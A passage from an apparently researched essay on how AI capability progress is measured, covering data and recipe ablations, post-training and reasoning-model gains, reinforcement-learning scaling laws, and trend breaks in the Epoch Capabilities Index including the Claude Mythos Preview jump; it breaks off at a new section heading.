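Patel and Han estimate that updating data and recipes together gives a 1.57-fold gain a year, or about 15-fold over six years. If the separate gains from data and recipes were fully independent in compute terms, they would multiply to about 44-fold.

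An invented example shows how these figures can be consistent. The table gives the score for each pairing of training data and model recipe at the same compute budget, in points above the oldest pairing. In this example, ten times the compute adds 10 points to any pairing's score.

| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 0 | 1.0 |
| New data | 6.1 | 11.8 |

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview from before the results were out, Patel described the plan as varying each factor while keeping the other at its best version. In the example, switching the newest pairing back to the old data lowers its score by 10.8 points, which would take 12 times the compute to make up. Switching back to the old recipe lowers it by 5.7 points, or 3.7 times the compute, and switching both back lowers it by only 11.8 points, or 15 times the compute. The new data and the new recipe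 work better together, so removing either one also removes the benefit of combining them. Multiplying the two gains therefore counts that benefit twice. The MIT ablations overestimated their combined gain for a similar reason.

A model that adds one effect for data and one for the recipe still explains 94% of the variance in these four scores, so an 88% fit is weak evidence that the two effects are independent.

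The ratio between the two gains is more reliable than either gain because it is the same whether a developer starts from the oldest pairing and adds improvements or starts from the newest and removes them. In the example, new data with the old recipe beats old data with the new recipe by 5.1 points, or 3.2-fold in compute (12.0 / 3.7).

The mismatch could also arise without any interaction. If scores flatten as they rise, the oldest pairing might gain 14 points from ten times the compute while pairings with one new part gain 10. The oldest pairing could then close a gap of 16.5 points, the sum of the two separate losses, with 15 times the compute instead of the 45 times needed at the slower rate.

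The 12% of variance that the linear model does not explain could be noise, interaction or both. These are hard to tell apart because Patel and Han trained each pairing in the grid with only one random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as its starting parameters. They used at least three seeds for the curves of score against compute.

In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five recipe changes in a small transformer, training 16 of the 32 possible combinations with two seeds each. All runs used the same corpus and about 10¹⁷ FLOP each. A standard method applied to the first set of runs alone gave an estimate of about 0.020 for the random variation in loss between runs. Comparing the repeated runs gave 0.0036, so several effects that had looked like noise were real.

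In Sengupta's results, Muon, a newer optimizer, lowered loss by about 0.063 in models with ordinary attention but by only 0.038 in models where a recurrent design replaced most of the attention layers. Because Sengupta trained only half the possible combinations of changes, this estimated interaction could also include a joint effect of the other three changes, a problem statisticians call aliasing. Another change, a gate on the output of attention, lowered loss by 0.019 when Sengupta added it alone to the baseline, but had almost no average effect across the combinations.

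Sengupta concludes that the largest gains mostly combine, and the model with all five changes had the lowest loss of those tested. But Muon's benefit varied by about 40% depending on the rest of the recipe.

### What the small runs leave out

Comparing models by benchmark scores probably favours data over recipe, because the makers of recent corpora often select text for its effect on those scores, while many recipe changes aim at lower loss, stable training or longer inputs. Recipe changes might show a larger effect on a test with long documents.

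The size of the runs also matters, and could raise or lower data's share. Patel and Han expect careful filtering to matter less for large models, which have spare capacity for mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large run would have to repeat it dozens of times. They cite evidence that this repetition works worse than training on a bigger corpus of lower average quality.

But old corpora were also small, a limit that tiny runs do not reach. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP needs about 6 billion tokens, which OpenWebText can supply. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 18 trillion, so it would have to go through OpenWebText some 2,000 times. The experiment does not measure the gain from having enough text, which would be very large at that scale.

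Small runs also understate the value of better recipes. In *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), Millidge argues that the main purpose of architecture research is to remove obstacles to larger runs, and that lowering loss at small scale is secondary. For example, QK-norm, which keeps the numbers inside attention from growing too large, barely changes a small model's loss but is vital for stable training at scale. Patel and Han take the same view, so they do not conclude from their result that model research mattered little.

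The recipe gain of 3.7 does not include mixture of experts, because OLMo-2 is a dense transformer. A 2-fold gain from mixture of experts, the figure that the MIT group used, would raise the recipe gain to 7.4. The 7-fold gain that Tian and colleagues predicted at 10²² FLOP would raise it to 26, more than twice the gain from data. The data gain is also incomplete, because the corpora contain no deliberately generated synthetic text and no examples that developers paid experts to write.

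The joint gain is also small next to other estimates. Ho and colleagues' estimate of 2.7-fold a year would compound to nearly 400-fold over six years, and the benchmark-based estimates are higher still. Either most software progress came from things that a run of 10¹⁹ FLOP on public text cannot capture, or the estimates from released models are too high. In both cases, applying the 66% share to software progress as a whole would be a mistake.

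An older project, *DataComp-LM*, gives some evidence about data at larger scale. Jeffrey Li and colleagues (2024) fixed the training recipe, supplied 240 trillion tokens of web text and invited researchers to compete at selecting training data from it. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the team's own best selection, which relied on a classifier to filter pages, scored 64% on MMLU after about 10²³ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3 8B scored 66% with 6.6 times the compute.

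Filtering therefore still seems to help at ten thousand times the scale of Patel and Han's largest runs. However, the figure of 6.6 does not isolate the effect of the data, because Llama 3 8B had a different recipe and Meta trained it on far more text than is efficient for a model of that size, probably to make a cheap model as good as possible.

A rough calculation in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also credits better data with a larger gain than better learning algorithms. Nanochat, a small open project, matches GPT-2 on tests from the DataComp-LM suite at about one six-hundredth of the cost. The essay divides that reduction into 8-fold from better data, 5-fold from better learning algorithms, and 15-fold from cheaper hardware and more efficient use of it. These figures are guesses, but they were made seven months before Patel and Han published.

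### Whether developers buy better data or discover it

Millidge argues that training data has improved more than model design, and that spending on expert-made data accounts for a large part of this. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes the second claim.

In the interview with Patel, Greenblatt estimated that frontier companies spend 10 or 20 times as much on compute as on data, and thought that undoing the last two doublings of expert data generation would not have made a huge difference. In Greenblatt's view, training tasks have improved mainly because researchers know better which ones to build and use AI to build them. Patel replied that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil makes up only about 1.5% of GDP. Patel added that companies spend less on data partly because data is harder to scale up than compute.

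Greenblatt's and Patel's arguments concern different questions. If a company divides its budget sensibly, the last dollar it spends on data buys about as much progress as the last dollar it spends on compute. If it spends 10 times as much on compute as on data, raising the compute budget by 10% should then bring about 10 times as much progress as raising the data budget by 10%. This supports Greenblatt on small changes, but it is weak evidence about how models would perform with no expert data, the case Patel's oil comparison addresses. Greenblatt's scenario of cutting expert data to a quarter lies between these cases, and neither he nor Patel offered a measurement of it.

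Patel and Han's experiment cannot settle this dispute, because their corpora contain only text that was already on the web. Greenblatt expected the improvement from OpenWebText to FineWeb, a later filtered corpus, to come almost entirely from better scraping and selection, with a smaller contribution from the growth of the web. On that view, the 12-fold gain counts as algorithmic progress, because researchers can find better filters by running experiments on chips. The experiment therefore supports Millidge's first claim, for public text and small models, without contradicting Greenblatt.

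*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) describes how Marin, an open project to build language models, chose its training data. The team removed duplicates and leaked benchmark answers from 152 open datasets, then sorted the remaining documents into 200 groups by topic and quality. It ran just over 1,000 small training experiments with different mixtures of these groups and fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the share of each group. The team then used the regression to choose the mixture for its large run. Improving data this way takes researchers and compute for experiments, just as improving architectures does. The best mixture for a small model may not be the best for a large one, and small tests of architectures carry the same risk.

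## Measuring the contribution of post-training and reasoning

The experiments above stop at the end of pre-training. Researchers have measured the next stage, post-training, less well than the other causes. Developers rarely publish how much compute post-training takes. It raises scores in mathematics and programming far more than in factual recall or creative writing, so the measured gain depends on the choice of test. Part of the gain comes from models writing much longer answers, which costs money every time someone uses them. Epoch AI had too little data to estimate a trend. The main yearly rate it knew of, 3-fold, comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing risks from its models. Anthropic calls the figure an informal estimate and gives no reasoning for it.

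### Converting a post-training gain into compute

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, used the compute-equivalent gain to measure methods that improve a finished model, including further training, better prompts and access to tools. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the method, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach that score, the gain is C′/C.

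Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they looked for published cases in which a small model with a post-training method beat a larger model without it. Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was equivalent to at least a 20-fold increase in training compute. Toolformer's fine-tuning did not improve its translation.

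The definition assumes that both models' compute was split efficiently between parameters and training text, but GPT-3's was not. According to the loss formula from Hoffmann's team, a run with an efficient split could have matched GPT-3's loss with about a third of the compute. This lowers the minimum estimate of Toolformer's gain from 20-fold to 7-fold.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original run | Cost of each use |
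|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | over 20× on facts and mathematics | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Chain of thought, which prompts the model to reason step by step | over 9× on many tests | none | 10× |
| Verification, in which a second copy of the model picks the best of 100 answers | over 26× on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200× |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text | about 5× on science, over 67× on mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
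| InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human examples and preferences | over 3,900× at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.31% | unchanged |

Epoch AI later summarised the usual gain as 5- to 30-fold per method. The InstructGPT figure is far outside that range because more pre-training does little to make a model follow instructions, so a model without the method would need enormously more compute to catch up. Such a figure applies to one narrow skill, so multiplying C by it would badly overstate the model's general ability. Gains also vary with model size. Chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more, but Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains when they repeated the calculation with newer models.

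### The first reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models, largely with reinforcement learning, to write out a long chain of steps before answering. OpenAI introduced the first, o1, in 2024. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated how much more pre-training the earlier GPT-4o would have needed to match o1.

One study fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reaches o1's score, and divided it by GPT-4o's. On GPQA Diamond, the ratio was about 9. The study repeated the calculation on two sets of competition mathematics problems and for several other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The ratios ranged from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10. The reasoning models had probably taken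 less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

The pairs are partly guesses. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1, not on GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from 3.5 Sonnet in more than its reasoning training. The curve is also probably too steep because it has no date term, so it attributes gains from later models' better methods to compute. The true gain from reasoning could therefore be larger than 10-fold.

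Ho and Berg also tried to separate reasoning training from the longer answers it makes possible. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without "extended thinking", so they compared 3.5 Sonnet with 3.7 Sonnet, first without extended thinking and then thinking at length. Training and thinking contributed about equally, or roughly 3.2-fold each for a 10-fold gain. But 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even without extended thinking, so the share they credit to training includes the effect of some extra computation in use.

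The split also depends on the order of the changes, as the division between compute and software did. Ho and Berg had no scores for 3.5 Sonnet with a long thinking budget. If a model not trained to reason makes poor use of extra tokens, a longer thinking budget alone would have added little, and reasoning training would account for more of the gain.

Extended thinking multiplied the number of tokens by a further 10 to 20, so a full answer from 3.7 Sonnet was some 20 to 60 times as long as one from 3.5 Sonnet. Customers pay for the extra length with every answer, whereas a developer who achieved the same score with a larger pre-training run would pay for that run once, although larger models also cost more to run. However, *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of a given benchmark score has fallen 5- to 10-fold a year, even though progress at the frontier has relied on more expensive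 models.

Reasoning helped on most tests. Ho and Berg compared the average scores of reasoning and non-reasoning models on each benchmark that Epoch AI tracks, and found essentially no improvement on only about 10% of them. The exceptions included GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken, and a test of creative writing. OpenAI also reported that an early version of o1 brought little gain in personal writing and editing.

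Reinforcement learning probably improves mathematics more than story writing because a program can check a mathematical answer but not the quality of a story, which makes the training signal clearer. Epoch AI likewise found that recent acceleration was concentrated in mathematics and programming. Most benchmarks have checkable answers, so the 10% figure probably understates the share of ordinary work that gained nothing.

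### One base model at successive stages

A cleaner method is to start from one pre-trained model and score it after each stage of post-training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports such scores for an open 32-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. The researchers first fine-tuned the model on about 2.25 million examples, most with written-out reasoning. They then trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), and finally used reinforcement learning for 750 steps. After the first release, they continued that run to 2,300 steps.

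| Test (score in %) | After fine-tuning | After DPO | 750 steps of reinforcement learning | 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| ZebraLogic, logic puzzles | 70.5 | 74.5 | 76.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench, precise instructions | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU, academic knowledge | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
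| PopQA, factual recall | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |

The last column of the table is the best evidence in it on reinforcement learning, because only the length of the run changed. Tripling that length raised the score on following precise instructions by 20 points and on competition mathematics by almost 6. Programming did not improve, and factual recall fell by a point. An average over these tests would depend almost entirely on how many tests of each kind it included.

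The extension took 21 days on 224 processors. This used about 113,000 processor-hours, or about 11% of the roughly 1.04 million used for all the stages of pre-training. Ettinger and colleagues stopped for lack of compute while scores were still rising.

The earlier columns are harder to interpret. The model scored 44% on the MATH benchmark before post-training and 96% after fine-tuning. The two tests used different procedures, but most of that gain is probably real. Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek's R1 generated most of the reasoning in the fine-tuning examples, so the stage that seems to have contributed most in mathematics was largely distillation. The processor-hours exclude the compute used for the teacher models.

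The order of the stages also mattered. Reinforcement learning improved the model more after DPO than directly after fine-tuning, so the score differences in the table would not be the same for every model.

### Scaling laws for reinforcement learning

Longer runs need their own scaling law, because a score cannot rise forever. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 processor-hours at Meta to find one. Most of their runs trained the same model, with 8 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. They fitted this curve to its success rate R on problems held out of training:

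R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting success rate, A the ceiling, C the reinforcement learning compute, M the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B the steepness of the curve. If R₀ is 20%, A is 60% and B is 1, the success rate is 40% when C equals M, 50% at 3M and 56% at 9M.

Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 processor-hours of their longest run, and it closely predicted the model's progress up to 100,000 hours. A developer can therefore estimate from a partial run how much a longer one would help, at least for the same model and data.

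In their ablations, as in pre-training research, a component's measured effect depended on the rest of the recipe. Adding more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer to an early recipe raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%. Removing it from the finished recipe made little difference, because other changes had already dealt with much of the same instability. Most components of the finished recipe affected how quickly the model improved, and few affected its ceiling.

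The starting model matters much more. Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, overtook the 8-billion-parameter model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. The two models also differ in training data and design, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of pre-training.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 36 combinations of pre-training and reinforcement learning in a controlled setting. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them to write out possible continuations, and used reinforcement learning to train them on puzzles with one correct solution.

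Models with lower pre-training loss solved more puzzles after a fixed amount of reinforcement learning. At the highest amount, the rank correlation between loss and puzzles solved had a magnitude of 0.99. Models trained on more games also gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. The best share of the budget for reinforcement learning therefore rose as the budget grew, from 5% to 32% for a model with 20 million parameters.

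If these results hold for language models, post-training makes no fixed contribution, because its effect depends on the pre-training before it, much as the gain from some algorithms depends on scale. Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, which they trained on mathematical text and tested at 14 points during pre-training. Their law applies only before scores flatten, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a model near the frontier.

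The early gains were also large partly because reinforcement learning compute started low. Khatri and colleagues report that DeepSeek's R1-Zero used reinforcement learning compute equal to 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Multiplying that by ten would raise the total training budget by only about a third, but a second tenfold increase would multiply the total by about 3.5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded for this reason that post-training compute could not keep growing at its recent rate for much more than a year.

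### Adding capability, drawing it out or paying for it in use

A higher score after post-training can have three explanations. The training may have added a capability, letting the model solve problems that its base model could not solve in any practical number of attempts. It may have made the model more reliable at using a capability that the base model already had. Or it may have taught the model to use more tokens on each problem, which shifts some of the compute from training to use.

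In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert, who also worked on Olmo 3, argues for the second claim. He compares post-training to the work of a Formula 1 team that starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then gains most of its speed from changes to the rest of the car. His team raised the average score of an earlier model, OLMoE Instruct, from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pre-training unchanged. This shows that post-training matters, but the average would also have risen if post-training had added capability rather than elicited it.

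The best evidence that post-training draws out abilities the base model already has comes from giving the base model more attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. A problem counted as solved if any of k attempts was correct. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

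Lucky guesses could explain such a result, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics questions, the base model solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained correct reasoning. By contrast, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts, so distillation added capability, although the teacher model already had it.

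Yue and colleagues tested modest training runs on fairly small models, and longer runs may do more. Khatri and colleagues cite an earlier project, ProRL, whose developers reported that prolonged reinforcement learning produced solution strategies beyond those of the base model. The chess experiments gave mixed results. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also reinforced wrong moves. For the larger models, success within 16 attempts hardly improved.

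The line between adding a capability and drawing out an existing one is blurred. If a base model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, it has a 64% chance of solving it at least once in 1,024. Making that many attempts helps when a program can pick out the correct one, as software tests often can, but it is of little use when nobody can tell which attempt is right.

Higher reliability can also amount to a new capability on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 50-step task about once in 200 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 99%, it completes the task about 60% of the time, even though it has learned no new kind of step.

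To tell the claims apart, researchers would have to score the base model and the trained model at several token budgets per problem, using the best available prompts for each. When the trained model writes one long answer, the base model would get as many shorter attempts as fit in the same number of tokens, and the same checker would choose among them.

| Claim | One attempt each | Equal tokens per problem | Very many attempts |
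|---|---|---|---|
| Training added capability | Trained model leads | Trained model leads | Trained model still leads |
| Training drew out capability | Trained model leads | Trained model leads | Base model catches up |
| Training shifted cost to use | Trained model leads | Little difference | Little difference |

The effect of reinforcement learning could differ from one skill to another, so the tests should include tasks unlike those used in that training. Researchers could also pre-train another base model for longer, using as much extra compute as the trained model used for reinforcement learning. Comparing the two models would show which use of the compute improved capabilities more.

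Outsiders could run most of this comparison on Olmo 3, because the Allen Institute for AI released its checkpoints from every stage. It also released 7-billion-parameter versions that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning. These versions skipped fine-tuning on other models' reasoning, which would have mixed the effect of distillation into the result. For frontier models, only the developers have the base models needed for the comparison.

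## Breaks in the capability trend around model releases

Capability began to rise faster on most of the scales researchers use when the first reasoning models came out. Outsiders can check this without access to frontier developers' base models. However, the timing fits several causes, and part of the acceleration may come from the scales themselves.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The ECI turns results on more than fifty benchmarks into one number per model. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability C and the benchmark's difficulty D:

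score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and α is the benchmark's slope, which measures how sharply the test separates weaker models from stronger ones. If α is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and a model one unit more capable scores 73%. If α is 2, the same two scores imply a gap of half a unit.

Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* explains that this makes it possible to compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI then sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. The zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The website Globaia, which charts the index, notes that Epoch AI refits the whole scale as new models and benchmarks arrive, which can move old scores by a few points.

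### Estimating a break

Epoch AI analyzed 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, keeping only the 17 that had the highest index score to date when they came out. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break date, tried 5,000 possible dates, and chose the one with the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose 8.3 points per year before that date and 15.5 points per year after it, an 85% increase in the rate, which Epoch AI rounds to 90%.

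Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI compared them using criteria that penalise extra parameters. The two-line model scored better by 5.2 points on the Akaike information criterion (AIC), an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1. On a stricter criterion, the ratio was 5.7 to 1. Both calculations count the break date as one parameter, which is probably too lenient, because searching 5,000 dates gives many chances to fit noise. Counting the search as three parameters would cut the AIC lead to 1.2 points, a ratio of about 1.8 to 1.

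Epoch AI also repeated the analysis on 2,000 resampled sets of models. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, so the trend very probably steepened. The date is less certain, with a 90% interval of almost a year and a half, from 17 March 2023 to 19 August 2024. For METR's time horizon, Epoch AI found a smaller acceleration of 40%, which shortens the doubling time by 29%, with the break in October 2024.

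This analysis did not test smooth curves, but an April 2026 study by Epoch AI compared eight candidate curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, predicted the next six months, then added one more observation and repeated the process. A curve that only fits noise will predict badly in this test.

The study covered the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks. All but WeirdML showed strong evidence of acceleration. Fitting separate lines to reasoning models and to all other models gave the best predictions. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each series, so the study supports acceleration more strongly than a sudden break.

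A single straight line predicted WeirdML results best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers have not targeted these conditions with reinforcement learning. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, too little to detect a moderate break reliably.

### Why a release date is not a cutoff

A jump at a known date looks like a regression discontinuity, one of the most credible designs outside randomized experiments. Suppose every student who scores at least 50 on an exam receives a scholarship. Students who score 49 and 50 are nearly alike, and luck largely decides who gets which score. If those with 50 later earn more, the scholarship is the likely cause.

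Model releases differ from the exam because few models come out near any given date and developers choose when to release them. A model's release date also does not determine whether it received reasoning training. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 without it five months after its first reasoning model. The exam's pass mark is fixed in advance, whereas Epoch AI estimated the break date from the same scores that the break is supposed to explain.

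An analysis based on model release dates can show that a capability measure rose faster after some date than before it, and roughly when the change happened. It can also provide evidence against a cause that arrived only after the acceleration began, but it cannot separate the effects of causes that arrived together.

### Reasoning models and the 2024 break

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break in the ECI and 24 days after the end of the break's 90% interval. This timing doesn't rule out reasoning models as the cause, because the method can date a sudden jump too early. Epoch AI required the two lines to meet, and such lines can only approximate a jump by bending before it happens.

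A September 2026 update from Epoch AI shows how large this effect could be. It fits separate lines to reasoning models and other models, without requiring the lines to meet, and finds that the best reasoning models improved by 14 points a year and the best other models by 6. On the day o1-preview came out, the reasoning line was 4.7 points above the other. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024, seven months before the first reasoning model was released. If the lines were required to meet, a real jump in September 2024 could therefore produce an estimated break in the spring.

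The scores in the same update also suggest that something other than reasoning training sped up first. Among models without reasoning training, the best score rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024. It then rose 3.5 points in less than four months, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June, and 11.1 points in the year to GPT-4.5, which is close to the pace of the reasoning models. GPT-4's score is uncertain, and in the later version of the index on Globaia's chart it is 122 instead of 126. Even with the lower score, the gain in the first year would be only about 4.5 points.

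Developers adopted reasoning training at different times, so using each developer's own adoption date allows a better test than using one date for the whole industry. The table compares the first reasoning model from each of four developers with an earlier model from the same company, using Epoch AI's September 2026 scores.

| Developer | Earlier model | First reasoning model | Gain in ECI points | Time between releases |
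|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, August 2024 (129.1) | o1-mini, September 2024 (136.6) | 7.6 | 5 weeks |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (133.1) | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (139.7) | 6.6 | 4 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, December 2024 (135.2) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, January 2025 (136.2) | 1.0 | 6 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 (134.3) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 (141.8) | 7.5 | 18 weeks |

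Three of the four developers gained about a year of progress at the old rate when they released their first reasoning models. A single industry-wide event could hardly explain jumps at three different times. DeepSeek provides the clearest comparison because R1 and V3 share a pre-training run. Google's first reasoning model gained little, but two months later Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 9 points more than Gemini 2.0 Pro. Reasoning training therefore very probably caused a jump in the level of the index.

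Whether it also caused the steeper slope since then is much less clear, because several other things changed in the same period. Developers used more compute for reinforcement learning. This was about 10% of pre-training compute for OpenAI's o3, according to Epoch AI's notes on training compute, while a slide from the launch of xAI's Grok 4, three months later, implied 100%. Models also used more compute to answer each question. The ECI records GPT-5.2 at a reasoning setting called "xhigh" and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with up to 64,000 tokens of thinking, options that earlier models did not have. Developers bought more training data from experts, much of it in mathematics and programming, and new benchmarks appeared in those subjects. The rate of 14 points a year reflects all these changes together.

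### The Claude Mythos Preview jump

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. The company reported the model's score on its own version of the ECI, which includes internal benchmarks. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that the gain was about 8 points, an increase that had previously taken about six months.

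The size of the acceleration depends heavily on where the break is placed. With a break at Opus 4.5, Anthropic's growth rate rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86-fold. With a break at Opus 4.6, it rises from 15.7 to 67.4, or 4.28-fold. In the second case the new slope depends on a single model, so the result is very sensitive to that model's release date and to any error in its score.

A larger training run is one plausible cause. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd points out that Mythos Preview costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large. Ryan Greenblatt guessed that training it took around 10²⁷ FLOP, but Anthropic has not published a figure. Opus 4.7, released nine days later, was back on the old trend. That would be expected if Mythos Preview's size had lifted it above the trend, but it would also fit a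 lucky result.

Anthropic may also have been catching up, as Todd notes that its models had trailed the industry on the ECI. Outsiders who converted Anthropic's figures to Epoch AI's scale put Mythos Preview at about 161, though Todd had heard that this was slightly too high. Epoch AI's trend line for reasoning models gives about 159.5 for that week, with a 90% prediction interval of roughly 157 to 164. Mythos Preview was therefore in line with the industry trend, even though it was a jump for Anthropic.

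AI-aided research would be the most consequential explanation, because it would mean that better models speed up the development of their successors. Anthropic's staff estimated in an informal poll that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, since research also needs compute. Todd, citing a lower estimate from Greenblatt, put the effect at about 1.2-fold. In any case, the people who built Mythos Preview mostly worked with weaker models. Anthropic interviewed them and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, but it did not publish the details.

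METR's autumn 2026 assessment of Anthropic covers a longer series because it includes later models, some of them unreleased. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This is close to the 1.86-fold estimate and far below the 4.28-fold one. Anthropic's trend probably steepened, and Mythos Preview was also unusually far above the trend for its date.

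The estimate depends on METR's choices. Other reasonable analyses gave between 1.1-fold and 2.9-fold, and including every developer's models gave 1.4-fold. The 1.4-fold figure may be more accurate if Anthropic was behind in 2025 and then caught up, but it may be too low if other developers had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. That conclusion is about the trend, so a single unusually large training run could still explain much of the jump in April. The 80% share that METR credited to AI applies to October 2026, and METR thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

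A larger training run and catching up are the most likely explanations for the April 2026 break, as Todd also concluded. AI assistance becomes a more plausible explanation for the following months, when Anthropic's researchers could use Mythos Preview and its successors.

The case also shows that such questions can take longer to settle with real data than in simulations. The Rosetta Stone simulations reliably detected a two-fold speed-up within two to three months. Seven months after Mythos Preview, METR's estimates for Anthropic still ranged from almost no acceleration to a nearly three-fold speed-up. By mid-August 2026, no model had beaten Claude Fable 5's June score of 162.5 on the industry-wide index, and the record was 2 points below Epoch AI's trend. In November, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, about 6 points above the trend, although some of that difference could come from refitting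 the scale. An analyst using the index could have reported a slowdown in August and an acceleration three months later.

### Limits on test-time compute

A model's score also depends on how much compute the evaluator allows it for each task. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, varied this limit on several benchmarks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its short cybersecurity tasks were solved only when a model could use 10 million tokens or more.

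Raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the best models' time horizon on these problems from roughly 2 hours to roughly 14 hours, at an 80% success rate. It also made the trend about 60% steeper for models released over the previous year.

Both effects occur because token use grows with task length. On AISI's cybersecurity problems and METR's software tasks, the number of tokens a model needed rose almost in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This lowers the newest models' scores, because they could have completed some of those tasks, but has little effect on older models, which would have failed them anyway.

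An unchanged limit can thus hide an acceleration, and raising the limit partway through a series can create a false one. Epoch AI's results may contain both errors. WeirdML's limit of five attempts might hide progress that shows up in the other series, while the ECI uses higher reasoning settings for newer models, so its measured gain includes the effect of more test-time compute. But on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model that AISI tried stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, as in coding.

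### Whether the scale has equal units

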